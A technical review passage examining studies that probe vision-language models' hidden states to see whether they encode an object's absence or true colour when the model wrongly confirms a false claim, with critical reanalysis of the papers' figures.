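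The test set contains no visible dogs. A classifier that always outputs "no dog" would score 100%, so the result can't show how well the probes separate pictures with and without dogs. The training photographs had no black rectangles, so the probes can't have learned to treat a rectangle as a sign of absence. The image tokens come before the question, so a probe on them uses only the picture, and its accuracy would be the same if the user had asked about a lamp.

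The probes don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the errors arise mainly in the output layer, because that layer reads only the final token of the prompt, while the probes read an average over many tokens. Information about the dog could be present in the other tokens and never reach the final one in a usable form.

Their second piece of evidence is that retraining the output layer alone reduces the errors. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 49.0% of the covered objects before retraining and 84.2% after. But the reported scores imply that its correct "yes" answers for visible objects fell from 95.4% to about 82%. Overall accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but a general shift towards "no" could account for much of that gain, because the model said "yes" too often to begin with.

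### Separate scores for present and absent objects

*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* provides the half of the comparison that the dog experiment lacks. Its detector reads neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, the step that follows attention. To select them, the researchers compared each neuron's activations on words that match the picture with its activations on words that don't:

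S = 1 − Σₖ √(P(k) · Q(k))

Here P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of matching and non-matching words whose activation falls into the k-th interval. S is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A classifier then labels each word using the neurons whose S is above a threshold, and the method answers "no" if it finds any word without a counterpart in the image. The main text describes this classifier as linear, but according to the appendix it is a small neural network with 128 hidden units.

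The researchers trained a detector for each of six models on VA-QA, their own dataset. They made its false questions by changing the subject, verb or object of a true description. They then applied the detectors without retraining to other benchmarks, including R-Bench, which contains questions about relationships between objects.

| Test set | Detector accuracy when the answer is yes | Detector accuracy when the answer is no |
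|---|---|---|
| VA-QA | 82.5–89.8% | 77.5–86.7% |
| R-Bench | 82.8–92.1% | 51.7–67.1% |
| POPE, random objects | 72.7–78.7% | 96.8–98.9% |
| POPE, adversarial objects | 72.4–78.2% | 89.9–94.5% |

The detectors are far better at recognising absent objects than present ones on POPE, but the pattern is reversed on R-Bench. A detector's bias on one benchmark may therefore be the opposite of its bias on another.

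The detector's advantage over the model is also uncertain. In the researchers' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 68.8% of the absent objects in POPE's adversarial set, while its detector rejected 91.5%. But in the rerun by Jayakumar and Thilak, the same model rejected 88% of them and accepted 78% of the present objects, almost exactly matching the detector's performance. Different prompts or ways of reading the answers may explain the discrepancy.

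*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025) found that presence was easier to detect than absence. The study showed Qwen3-VL-4B simple drawings of two to five coloured shapes and trained a logistic regression probe at each of the model's 36 layers. For questions such as "Does this image have a green shape?", the probes were better at confirming a colour that was there than at rejecting one that wasn't. The gap widened when the question combined colour and shape, as in "Does this image have a green square?" Accuracy was fairly high and stable across the layers for present combinations, but consistently low for absent ones.

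This study, written for a university course, is weak evidence about hidden states because its probes used attention maps, averaged over all heads in a layer. These maps record which positions the model draws information from, not the information itself. The model answered 99.5% of the questions about combined shape and colour correctly, so it must have encoded which combinations were absent, but in a form that the probes missed.

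### Why absence can be harder to detect

For a single object, a linear probe can't decode presence better than absence, because the same probe predicts both. If sigmoid(w · h + b) is the probability that a lamp is absent, then sigmoid(−w · h − b) is the probability that it is present. Swapping the labels only reverses the signs of the weights and bias, so the AUROC stays the same. If the probe is more accurate on present objects than on absent ones, its threshold for predicting "present" may be too low, for instance because the object was present in most training examples. Raising the threshold would increase accuracy on absent objects and reduce it on present ones. The two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gap would remain after this change.

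An object's size matters too. If a lamp covers 4 of LLaVA's 576 image patches, they make up only 0.7% of an average over all image tokens, and the average may look much like that of a room without a lamp. The resulting errors are present objects judged absent. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that in simulated traffic scenes, an object's presence becomes harder to read as its distance increases. Small objects may also contribute to the detectors' low accuracy on present objects in POPE.

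Combinations are different, because their parts can all be present when the combination is absent. Suppose the hidden state contains one feature for "green somewhere in the picture" and another for "square somewhere in the picture":

| Picture | Green | Square | Green square present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green square, red circle | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Green circle, red square | 1 | 1 | No |
| Green circle, red triangle | 1 | 0 | No |

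A probe that adds the two features and requires a total above 1.5 detects every green square, but it also wrongly detects one in the second picture. No other threshold helps, because the first two pictures have identical features. All of the probe's errors are on absent combinations. It can avoid them only if the model encodes which colour belongs to which shape.

The same reasoning applies to relationships. A picture of a dog beside a bed contains both objects mentioned in "Is the dog on the bed?", which could explain the detectors' poor accuracy on false questions in R-Bench. It doesn't explain the gap Geetha and colleagues found for colour alone. It also doesn't apply to the lamp in the opening example, unless the user describes the lamp in more detail and the room contains something that matches each part of the description.

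Training may also make absence harder, because ordinary captions mostly describe what a picture shows and a model gets little practice in expressing what is missing. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested models on about 79,000 examples, including searches for images that contain one object but not another. The models often performed no better than chance. To address this, the researchers trained CLIP further on millions of synthetic captions with negations. These results concern negated language, however, and a model could fail to understand "no lamp" while its hidden states still perfectly distinguish a room with a lamp from one without.

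A room without a lamp also lacks thousands of other objects, and a model has no obvious reason to encode each absence separately. It seems more likely that the lamp feature is weak or missing in the image tokens, and that the model represents the absence as a distinct signal only once the text mentions a lamp. In models like LLaVA, where the question follows the image, a direct signal that the claim is false can therefore appear only in the text tokens.

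### What a high average can hide

Pooled accuracy does put a limit on how badly a probe can perform on false confirmations. Let A be the pooled accuracy and q the share of test cases that are false confirmations. In the worst case, all of the probe's errors fall on them, and its accuracy there is

1 − (1 − A) / q

or zero if this number is negative. In the dog experiment, the model affirmed 34 of the 177 covered dogs and the worst reported image-token probe made nine errors, so it must have caught at least 25 of the 34, or 74%. On the adversarial POPE questions, with only 182 false confirmations in 3,000 answers, a probe with almost the same pooled accuracy, 95%, could have caught as few as 32 of them, or 18%.

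The limit is most useful when the model is often wrong. Qwen2.5-VL gave the wrong answer about the image in 65.5% of the CIFAR-10 conflicts. If half of the test pairs for the agreement probe were conflicts, these errors would make up about a third of all pairs, and a probe with 98% accuracy could miss at most 6% of them. Hua and colleagues don't report this split.

Pooled accuracy does not show whether a probe can tell absent from present objects in harder images. A small or blurred object, or a close look-alike, can mislead the model and the probe for the same reason, so the probe's errors may be concentrated on the claims that the model wrongly affirms.

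## What do the hidden states show when the model wrongly confirms the object?

No published study appears to have trained a linear probe on absent objects that users claim are present and then reported its accuracy on only the claims that the model affirmed. The nearest evidence suggests that hidden states often differ between false and true confirmations, though how clearly depends on where and how researchers read them. Some pooled results are high enough to guarantee that a probe detected most false confirmations. In two other experiments, a model answered yes to everything, so it wrongly confirmed every false claim. *Encoded but Disconnected* finds the right answer in the middle layers in 68% to 91% of errors, but in most of those errors the model denies an object that is there.

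### What the pooled results guarantee

Among the larger tests, the detector from *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* comes closest to the lamp case. It uses the activity of neurons at the words of a yes/no question. The researchers trained it only on questions that the model had answered correctly, so the training data contained no false confirmations. Their plots show that these neurons were highly active for absent words whether the model answered correctly or not, even when the probability of "no" was low.

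The paper gives no accuracy for false confirmations alone, but its other figures set a minimum, by the same worst-case reasoning as for pooled accuracy. If a model affirms a share f of the absent objects and the detector misses a share m, the detector catches at least 1 − m/f of the false confirmations. Similar arithmetic gives a maximum for false alarms on true claims that the model affirmed. These are the limits for POPE's adversarial questions:

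| Model | Absent objects the model affirms | Absent objects the detector misses | False confirmations flagged, at least | Affirmed true claims flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 31.2% | 8.5% | 73% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 18.1% | 6.0% | 67% | 25% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (7B) | 45.2% | 7.5% | 83% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 34.8% | 7.7% | 78% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 10.9% | 5.5% | 50% | 28% |
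| Gemma3 (12B) | 20.7% | 10.1% | 51% | 26% |

The model answered yes to both the true and the false claims, but even in the worst case, each detector flags a larger share of the false ones. The neurons therefore carry information about whether a claim is true that the model's answer does not reflect.

The guarantee depends on how often the model falsely confirms absent objects. With Jayakumar and Thilak's lower figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B (12% of absent objects, not 31%), the detector catches at least 30% of the false confirmations and flags at most 28% of the affirmed true claims, a guaranteed difference of only 2 percentage points. The limits are also much weaker for relationships. On R-Bench, LLaVA-1.5's detector is guaranteed to catch only 20% of the false confirmations, while it flags at most 11% of the affirmed true claims. The detector is also a small neural network, so these results don't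 show that a linear probe would do as well.

*The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a linear probe on questions with false premises. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 deceptive questions, such as what three dogs are doing when the picture shows two, and 1,000 normal ones. The probe's input was the scores that the model gives to every vocabulary entry just before its first word. The output layer computes these scores as a linear function of the normalised final hidden state, so a linear probe on the scores is also a linear probe on that state.

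They trained on 100 questions of each kind and tested on the rest. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original questions, the probe reached 92.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.972. The model wrongly confirmed the object in 720 of the 900 deceptive test questions, and the probe missed 65 of the 900. Even if all 65 were among the 720, the probe caught 655 of them, or 91%.

This is a high minimum for an ordinary linear probe, but it is weaker evidence about missing objects than it seems. The deceptive questions mix non-existent objects with wrong counts, attributes and other errors, and the main results pool them. Zhao and colleagues also found that a classifier using CLIP alone, without any language model, identified deceptive questions well, which they interpret as a sign of bias in the dataset. GPT-4 wrote the deceptive and non-deceptive questions from different instructions, so the probe may partly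 be detecting differences in wording.

A black picture is the extreme version of the lamp case, because it lacks every object that a question could mention. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions, once with the real image and once with a black one. They trained a linear probe at every layer, on the hidden state of the last text token, to distinguish the real images from the black ones. At each model's best layer, the probe's balanced accuracy was at least 0.99.

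The models' behaviour varied far more, with the share of invented answers to black images ranging from 1.1% to 99.4%. For the model with the highest share, the probe must have detected at least 98% of the cases with invented answers. The newest models tested, from the Qwen3-VL family, mostly refused to answer, while Pixtral-12B invented an answer in 72% of cases.

A black picture differs from a photograph in almost every respect, so a probe that can tell them apart may not be able to detect that a lamp is missing from a photograph. Hong and Quan conclude only that the models' invented answers do not come from a failure to register that the image is missing. Their probe doesn't show that the hidden states contain the answer to the question, or that the model uses the information the probe detects.

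### Wrong "yes" and wrong "no"

*Encoded but Disconnected* applies the logit lens to the first 200 errors that each of three models made on POPE's adversarial questions, at the last text position, where the model is about to answer. The paper counts an error as containing the right answer if that answer is the lens's top word in at least one layer of a chosen window. This held for 74.5% of the errors from LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% from InternVL3-8B.

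The rates combine wrong "no" answers, where the model denies an object that is in the picture, with wrong "yes" answers, where it confirms an object that is absent. This section is about the wrong "yes" answers. According to the paper's main text, the right answer appears in the middle layers in 95% to 100% of the wrong "no" answers but in under 5% of the wrong "yes" answers.

The same split would appear if the lens gave "yes" in the middle layers for every question, regardless of the picture. The middle layers would then seem to contain the right answer whenever the model wrongly said "no", but never when it wrongly said "yes". This explanation fits LLaVA's results almost exactly. The model's 200 errors consist of 148 wrong "no" answers and 52 wrong "yes" answers, so a constant "yes" would be right for 74.0% of them. The reported rate is 74.5%, a difference of one error.

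The results of the paper's correction experiment are also consistent with a constant push towards "yes". The experiment adds the lens scores from layer 12 of LLaVA to the model's final scores. If that layer encoded whether the object was present, this would help correct both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. The addition corrected 122 of the 142 wrong "no" answers whose hidden states had seemed to contain the right answer, and 6 of the 7 whose hidden states had not. It corrected none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers, even at double strength.

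For the other two models, the paper's own figures disagree. It assigns each model a "prior", the answer it tends to give by default, and divides the errors into three classes:

- *prior-override*, if the wrong answer matches the model's prior;
- *encoded-but-disconnected*, if it does not match and the right answer appears in the middle layers;
- *perception failure*, if it does not match and the right answer does not appear there.

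The main text places all models' wrong "yes" answers in the first class. But the appendix gives Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 a prior of "no", which puts their wrong "no" answers in that class and their wrong "yes" answers in the other two. Under that definition, the class counts show how often the hidden states contained the right answer when the model wrongly said "yes". The overall rates give another estimate. Qwen2.5-VL's rate of 91.0% corresponds to 182 errors, and only 158 of its errors are wrong "no" answers, so at least 24 of the 182 must be wrong "yes" answers.

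| Model | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "yes" with "no" in the middle layers, main text | By class counts | By overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 148 | 52 | Under 5% | Not available | At least 1 (2%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 158 | 42 | Under 5% | 18 (43%) | At least 24 (57%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 84 | 116 | Under 5% | 16 (14%) | At least 53 (46%) |

(These counts assume that every wrong answer began with "yes" or "no".)

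The last three columns cannot all be right. A separate run for the correction experiments, which used its own choice of layers, gives 24 of 42 for Qwen and 56 of 111 for InternVL3, close to the last column. So in these two models, "no" may well be the lens's top word in at least one middle layer for about half the false confirmations. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the window covers 12 layers in Qwen and 21 in InternVL3, and a top word that changes from layer to layer will often match the right answer in one of them by chance. To interpret it, we would also need to know how often "no" is the top word in the same layers when the object is present and the model correctly says "yes", and that comparison is missing.

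The paper describes LLaVA's prior as leaning towards "yes", yet nearly three quarters of the model's errors are wrong "no" answers. Jayakumar and Thilak's counts imply a similar imbalance on the adversarial questions, with 326 wrong "no" answers and 182 wrong "yes" answers. LLaVA's middle layers can therefore lean towards "yes" while its final answers lean towards "no".

The headline rates are of little use for false confirmations. In LLaVA, the lens shows almost no sign of the right answer when the model chooses its first word, though a trained probe might detect one.

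### The absent lamp at the image tokens

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a 2026 LessWrong post, looks elsewhere in the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and finds a clear difference. The model is asked questions such as "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 pictures without the named object, and it says yes every time. It also says yes in all 39 cases where the object is present. The experiment is small, covering one model and 13 object categories, and is the work of one author, who wrote the code and results with AI assistance.

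The post uses a *Jacobian lens*, a method from the AI company Anthropic. The lens estimates how, on average over many inputs, a small change to a hidden state would alter the scores of words the model might produce now or later. It can therefore rank the vocabulary at any layer and position, much as the logit lens does. The author recorded the lens's rank for an object's name at LLaVA's image tokens, out of 32,000 vocabulary entries, with 1 being the strongest.

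| Object | Median rank, Jacobian lens | Median rank, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The model answered yes every time, so the first two rows compare true claims it confirmed with false claims it confirmed, which is the comparison a test of false confirmations needs. The logit lens gives similar results, so the difference doesn't depend on the newer method. The medians don't show how much the two groups overlap, so they can't be converted into an accuracy, and the author didn't train a classifier.

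The third row shows that merely naming an absent object in the question raises it from rank 430 to 111, as if the picture contained slightly more of it. This can happen only because the author put the question before the image. When the image comes first, as is more usual, the image tokens hold no information from the question, so an absent object should have the same rank whether or not the user claims it is there.

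The unusual order may also have contributed to the 39 wrong answers. On POPE's random absent objects, Jayakumar and Thilak found that the same model wrongly answered yes only 43 times in 1,500. In the experiment with the 39 wrong answers, the model never answered no, so the result may not carry over to prompts where it rejects most false claims.

At the position where LLaVA chooses its first word, its preference for "yes" over "no" is almost the same whether the object is present or absent. The author measured this preference at each layer and found that it began to climb around layer 13, peaked around layer 20 and remained positive at the output. This supports the explanation that LLaVA's middle layers favour "yes" whatever the picture shows, although the image and question were in a different order from the one used in *Encoded but Disconnected*.

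When the model was asked to choose between two objects, as in "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", it gave exactly the right word in 75 of 78 cases, with the objects presented in both orders. The author counts 77 as correct, including two where the model answered "Dalmatian" for a dog. So the yes/no errors don't come from an inability to see the objects. But choosing is easier than answering yes or no, because the model only needs a stronger signal for the dog than for the lamp. To reject the lamp on its own, it has to treat a weak signal as absence.

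*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* found a similar gap in human-checked answers from LLaVA-1.5, using questions that didn't list the options. The model correctly answered 88.6% of open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?" When yes/no questions about the same pictures named the wrong subject, action or object, it rejected only 48.0% of them.

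### Workers in no danger

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), a study of building sites, provides the most complete set of linear probes on false confirmations, although the false claim concerns the distance between two objects that are both present. Models had to answer HAZARD or SAFE depending on whether a worker was close enough to an excavator to be in danger. Zhou made 355 pairs of edited photographs. In each pair, the same worker was pasted into the same scene, once near the excavator and once at a safe distance. A model that answers HAZARD to the second picture wrongly confirms a suggested danger, much as it might wrongly agree that a lamp is beside the sofa when it is across the room.

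Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a HAZARD answer to 263 of the 355 safe pictures. InternVL3.5-8B gave it to all 710 pictures, safe and dangerous alike.

Zhou averaged the hidden states over all token positions in each layer and trained separate logistic regression probes for the worker, the excavator and the distance between them. Zhou trained the object probes on 194 other photographs that showed one or both objects. In Qwen, they reached an AUROC of 1.000 for the worker and 0.999 for the excavator. For the distance probe, Zhou kept both pictures in each pair in the same fold during cross-validation. The two pictures had opposite labels, so recognising the scene could not help the probe.

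| Model and source of the judgement | AUROC, near against far | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, its own answer | 0.681 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, probe | 0.824 | 74.6% |
| InternVL3.5, its own answer | 0.633 | 50.0% |
| InternVL3.5, probe | 0.913 | 83.1% |

The last row is the clearest direct measurement available. InternVL3.5 always answered HAZARD, so its confirmations were false for the safe pictures and true for the dangerous ones. The probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.913, even though the model's answers were the same for both. The AUROC may be slightly too high because Zhou chose the best layer using the same pairs.

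Qwen gave both answers, so its false alarms need a separate count. Zhou assigned each of the 263 to the first stage at which the probes failed:

| What the probes showed | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Worker, excavator and distance all correct | 154 (58.6%) |
| Both objects found, distance wrong | 47 (17.9%) |
| Worker or excavator missed | 22 (8.4%) |
| Remaining cases, assigned to the decision | 40 (15.2%) |

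The last row does not seem to fit the definitions, because a distance reading is either correct or wrong once the probes have found both objects. Its 40 cases may belong in the first row. The distance probe was certainly right in 154 of the false alarms and wrong in 47, so its accuracy on false alarms is between 59% and 82%, depending on the remaining cases. A linear probe could therefore read the safe distance in most of the cases where Qwen wrongly reported danger.

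Another probe, on Qwen's final token, distinguished false alarms from correctly cleared pictures with an AUROC of 0.795. The probe detects the model's behaviour, since the worker is at a safe distance in both groups. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction for distance, so the two groups differ mostly in something other than how close the worker seems to be.

On 140 unedited photographs, half of them with a worker in the danger zone, the distance probe's AUROC fell to 0.521, which is close to guessing. Each edited picture contained one upright worker on roughly the same strip of ground, while the unedited ones had several workers, varied viewpoints and labels based on human judgement. The probe may have learned a feature of the edited scenes that doesn't correspond to danger in general.

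In a test very close to the lamp case, Zhou also removed the worker from all 355 scenes but kept the question, which still referred to "the visible worker". Qwen answered HAZARD for 11% of these pictures and InternVL3.5 for all of them. The study reports only the models' answers and scores for these scenes, not readings from the worker probe. Those readings would have measured almost exactly what is missing from the literature, namely whether the hidden states register that an object is absent when the question presupposes it and the model answers as if it were present.

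### How a readable fact can leave the answer unchanged

Zhou describes the model's answer with a short equation that also helps to explain the lamp. Let S be the model's score for HAZARD over SAFE, so that it answers HAZARD when S is above zero:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 1 if the worker is near the machine and 0 if not, Δ is the average change in score when the worker moves closer, b is the average score for a safe picture, and ε is everything else that varies between pictures. For InternVL3.5, b is 8.03 and Δ is 1.03, so the average score rises from 8.03 for a distant worker to 9.06 for a near one. This change is in the right direction, but both averages are far above zero and the answer never changes. For Qwen, b is 0.68 and Δ is 0.62, so some safe pictures score below zero and the model judges them safe.

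Part of a linear probe's advantage comes from having its own constant, which lets it place the boundary between the two groups. But AUROC doesn't depend on the constant, and in InternVL3.5 the answer score still has an AUROC of only 0.633, compared with 0.913 for the probe. Much of the information about distance is evidently lost or obscured by other differences by the time the model computes its score.

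The same equation may explain why LLaVA could choose between a lamp and a dog but not reject a lamp. If the model adds a large constant in favour of any object that the user names, it will say yes when asked about either object alone. When the user names both, the equal constants cancel out, and the model picks the object with the stronger visual signal. This explanation fits the 39 wrong answers and the nearly perfect choices, but the forum post doesn't measure the constant.

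Differences in token position also explain much of the apparent contradiction between the LLaVA results. A lens applied at the image tokens can show which objects the picture contains, while at the last position it shows which answer the model favours. For LLaVA, that answer is "yes" whether or not the object is present. The two readings are compatible, because a model can encode that the picture contains little resembling a lamp without ever computing that the user's claim is false.

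It is less certain that the second fact is missing from the last position. The logit lens measures only the words "yes" and "no", whereas a trained probe can use any direction in the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues' probe, trained at this position on the same model, detected at least 91% of the deceptive questions that the model accepted. If the probe picked up the mismatch between question and picture, the fact is present in a form that the lens does not detect. But the probe may have relied on the wording of the questions, in which case the fact may be absent. A probe trained at the last position on Zhou's paired pictures, or on POPE questions with the same object present and absent, could settle this, because the wording would be identical in both groups.

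InternVL3.5's 355 false confirmations include every safe picture, easy and hard. LLaVA, by contrast, rejects 88% of POPE's adversarial objects, so its false confirmations are only the 12% that were hardest to reject, which are also the cases most likely to mislead a probe. An AUROC of 0.913 on a model that raises the alarm every time therefore probably overstates how well the same probe would do on the rarer mistakes of a more discriminating model.

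## Do the results hold for false claims about colour, count and other attributes?

When a model gets an object's colour, material or shape wrong, a probe can usually still recover the right value from the model's hidden states. The results for counts are more mixed. In most of these experiments, however, the false value comes from the model's learned associations, such as that bananas are yellow, rather than from a user's claim.

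A false attribute should be easier to check than a missing object. If a user asks why a red traffic light is green, the light is still in the picture, so a probe can use only the image tokens that cover it. There are only about a dozen common colours, and any evidence for red is also evidence against green. If a user asks about a lamp in a room without one, there is no similar positive evidence against the lamp, so the probe has to infer its absence from a weak lamp signal across the whole image.

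This advantage has limits. Some attribute values don't exclude each other the way red and green do, since a chair can be both wood and leather. The probe also has to read the colour at the right object, or a green car next to the traffic light will cause an error. Hua and colleagues' agreement probe fell short on only one dataset, which was about an attribute, the colours of birds.

### Reading the true value at the object

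Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 photographs with questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" Each prompt listed all the permitted answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes) in random order. The photographs come from Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), a dataset that marks each object's location and labels attributes that the object has or lacks.

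Their probe, VELens, builds on the logit lens. At every layer, it ranks the whole vocabulary for each image token inside the object's marked region. It then calculates the share of competing values that rank below the value being tested. If "red" outranks nine of the ten other colours, the score is about 0.9. The probe averages these scores over the object's tokens to get one number per layer. Logistic regression then combines these numbers into a probability that the object is red.

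The classifier therefore has about 30 inputs instead of the thousands of entries in a hidden state. But ranking words is not a linear operation, so VELens is not a linear probe on the hidden states. The baseline in the same paper is. It averages the hidden states over the object's tokens and trains a separate linear classifier for each value at each layer. These are the AUROCs for telling values that an object has from values that it lacks:

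| Probe | LLaVA: colour | LLaVA: material | LLaVA: shape | Qwen: colour | Qwen: material | Qwen: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based, one per value | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Rank-based, shared by all values | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Linear classifier, one per value | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The plain linear probe does nearly as well as the best rank-based one on Qwen, and the gap on LLaVA is moderate. The rank-based method is more useful when training examples are scarce or when the probe is applied to a value it was not trained on. The plain linear probe cannot handle new values because it needs a separate classifier for each one.

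To answer the question, a model also has to find the right object, so Veikherman and colleagues combine the attribute probe with an object probe and count the evidence as encoded only if both detect it. The best object probe measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to image tokens inside and outside the marked region. Combined with the attribute probe, it reaches an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, compared with 0.94 and 0.90 for a rank-based object probe. Both object probes learn to tell the object's region from the rest of the image. They don't test whether an object is absent, as in the lamp case, because every question concerns an object that is in the picture.

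The combined probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that the models usually encode the attribute but fail to use it. They do not report the corresponding percentages for the linear baseline.

### What an imperfect probe can establish

A probe can fail to detect evidence that is there, or falsely detect it by coincidence. Veikherman and colleagues therefore use two edited versions of each picture to derive limits on the true share of the model's errors with encoded evidence. One version makes the object stand out and the other makes it harder to recognise, but neither changes the right answer.

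Let μ be the true share and d the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence. Let d₊ be the share in which it finds evidence once the object stands out, and d₋ the share once the object is degraded. The theorem states that

1 − (1 − d) / (1 − d₋) ≤ μ ≤ d / d₊

Suppose the probe detects evidence in 80% of errors, in 90% after highlighting the object, and in 5% after blurring it. The lower limit is 1 − 0.20 / 0.95, or 79%, and the upper limit is 0.80 / 0.90, or 89%.

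The lower limit on μ, the share of errors that contain evidence, comes from the 20% of errors in which the probe finds nothing. Some of these may contain evidence that the probe missed, and the rest contain none. If the probe finds nothing in at least 95% of the errors without evidence, then 0.95 × (1 − μ) cannot exceed 0.20, so μ must be at least about 79%. The upper limit comes from the other 80% of errors, in which the probe does find evidence. If it finds evidence in at least 90% of the errors that contain it, then 0.90 × μ cannot exceed 0.80, so μ can be at most about 89%.

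Both steps rest on an assumption the paper calls *probe dominance*. The probe must find real evidence in the original pictures at least as well as it finds evidence in the highlighted ones. It must also be at least as likely to find nothing when the evidence is truly missing as when the object has been degraded. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows which errors truly lack the evidence.

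The second half of the assumption is more doubtful. Blur or noise destroys most of what a picture shows about an object, but a model that misperceives a dark brown table as black has probably encoded something close to brown. The probe may then find "evidence" for brown far more often than it would in a degraded picture. Suppose it does so in 60% of the errors that lack real evidence, and detects all the real evidence. If 50% of errors contain real evidence, the probe finds evidence in 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 80% of errors. The formula again gives a lower limit of 79%, far above the true 50%.

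In the actual experiment, the researchers highlighted the object by blurring its surroundings and degraded it by adding noise at 30% strength. This gave lower limits of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, which imply that the probe still found evidence in about 31% of LLaVA's errors and 23% of Qwen's after the noise was added. The limits therefore hold if the probe's false-alarm rate, among errors that truly lack the evidence, is no higher than those percentages. This condition is much easier to meet than the 5% ceiling in the worked example, so the choice of mild noise makes the limits more believable. The upper limits add little information. In a LLaVA run for which the paper gives both rates, highlighting raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which would put the upper limit at about 97%.

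The right answer can also get a high score when the hidden states favour the wrong one. If the light is red and the model answers "orange", "red" can rank above nine of the ten other colours and still rank below "orange". The probe's score may then indicate red, even though the picture's encoding favours the model's mistake. To rule this out, researchers would have to run the same probe on the wrong value and compare the two scores, but the paper reports the probe's result for the true value only. This comparison is essential for a user's false claim, because the user has named one particular wrong colour.

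An intervention offers some independent support for the probe's results. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention that the text tokens pay to the object's region by a factor of about seven before renormalisation. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not, a difference in the expected direction, but it also made about 5% of the right answers wrong. About three quarters of the errors with supposedly encoded evidence remained, and the 12% correction rate suggests that the probe missed evidence in some of the other errors, unless those corrections were due to chance.

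### The blue banana

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour each object was. They counted an answer as a success if the model's final score for the colour in the picture was higher than its score for the object's usual colour.

They trained logistic regression probes at ten depths in the seven models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results at a relative depth of about 0.1, with the probe's average confidence in the picture's colour for successes and failures:

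| Model | Failures out of 493 | Probe AUROC | Confidence, successes | Confidence, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 212 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| DeepSeek-Janus | 59 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 22 | 0.995 | 0.892 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2-VL | 137 | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 0.976 | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33 | 0.939 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| LLaVA-Next | 136 | 0.865 | 0.517 | 0.521 |

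The probe's AUROC exceeds 0.86 in every model, and the probe is about as confident when the model answers with the usual colour as when it answers with the colour in the picture. InternVL2 provides the best evidence, with 212 failures in which the probe's confidence averages 0.961. Most studies of absent objects do not separate their results by outcome in this way.

It is less clear what the probes detect. The paper says they classify the visual attribute but does not list the classes. Its limitations section recommends training probes on specific attribute labels as a more targeted test, which suggests that these probes separate recoloured pictures from ordinary ones. If so, a probe could succeed by picking up traces of the editing, or a general sign that something looks odd, without detecting that the banana is blue. An AUROC of 1.000 after a tenth of the layers would also fit that explanation.

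Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also looked for what separates models that follow the picture from those that don't. Across the seven models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the final logit gap (the final score for the picture's colour minus the score for the usual one), but only 0.198 with encoding strength. They conclude that models fail when they weigh the picture's colour against the usual one, not when they encode the picture.

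The contrast is weaker than it appears from the two numbers. A success is defined as a positive logit gap, so a model with larger gaps will tend to have more successes. Encoding strength is the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured picture and the ordinary one, not the probe's accuracy. This distance is 47 times as large in DeepSeek-Janus as in LLaVA-Next, but the models may simply use numbers of different sizes in their hidden states. A ranking of seven models by raw distance is therefore weak evidence of which one encodes colour best.

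Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. In nine of the ten models, the distance was about as large for failures as for successes, or larger. The exception was LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the distance was 20% larger for successes, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Hidden states therefore differ between a blue and a yellow banana even when the model answers "yellow", and the paper's patching experiments indicate that such differences can affect the answer.

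### When the picture itself misleads

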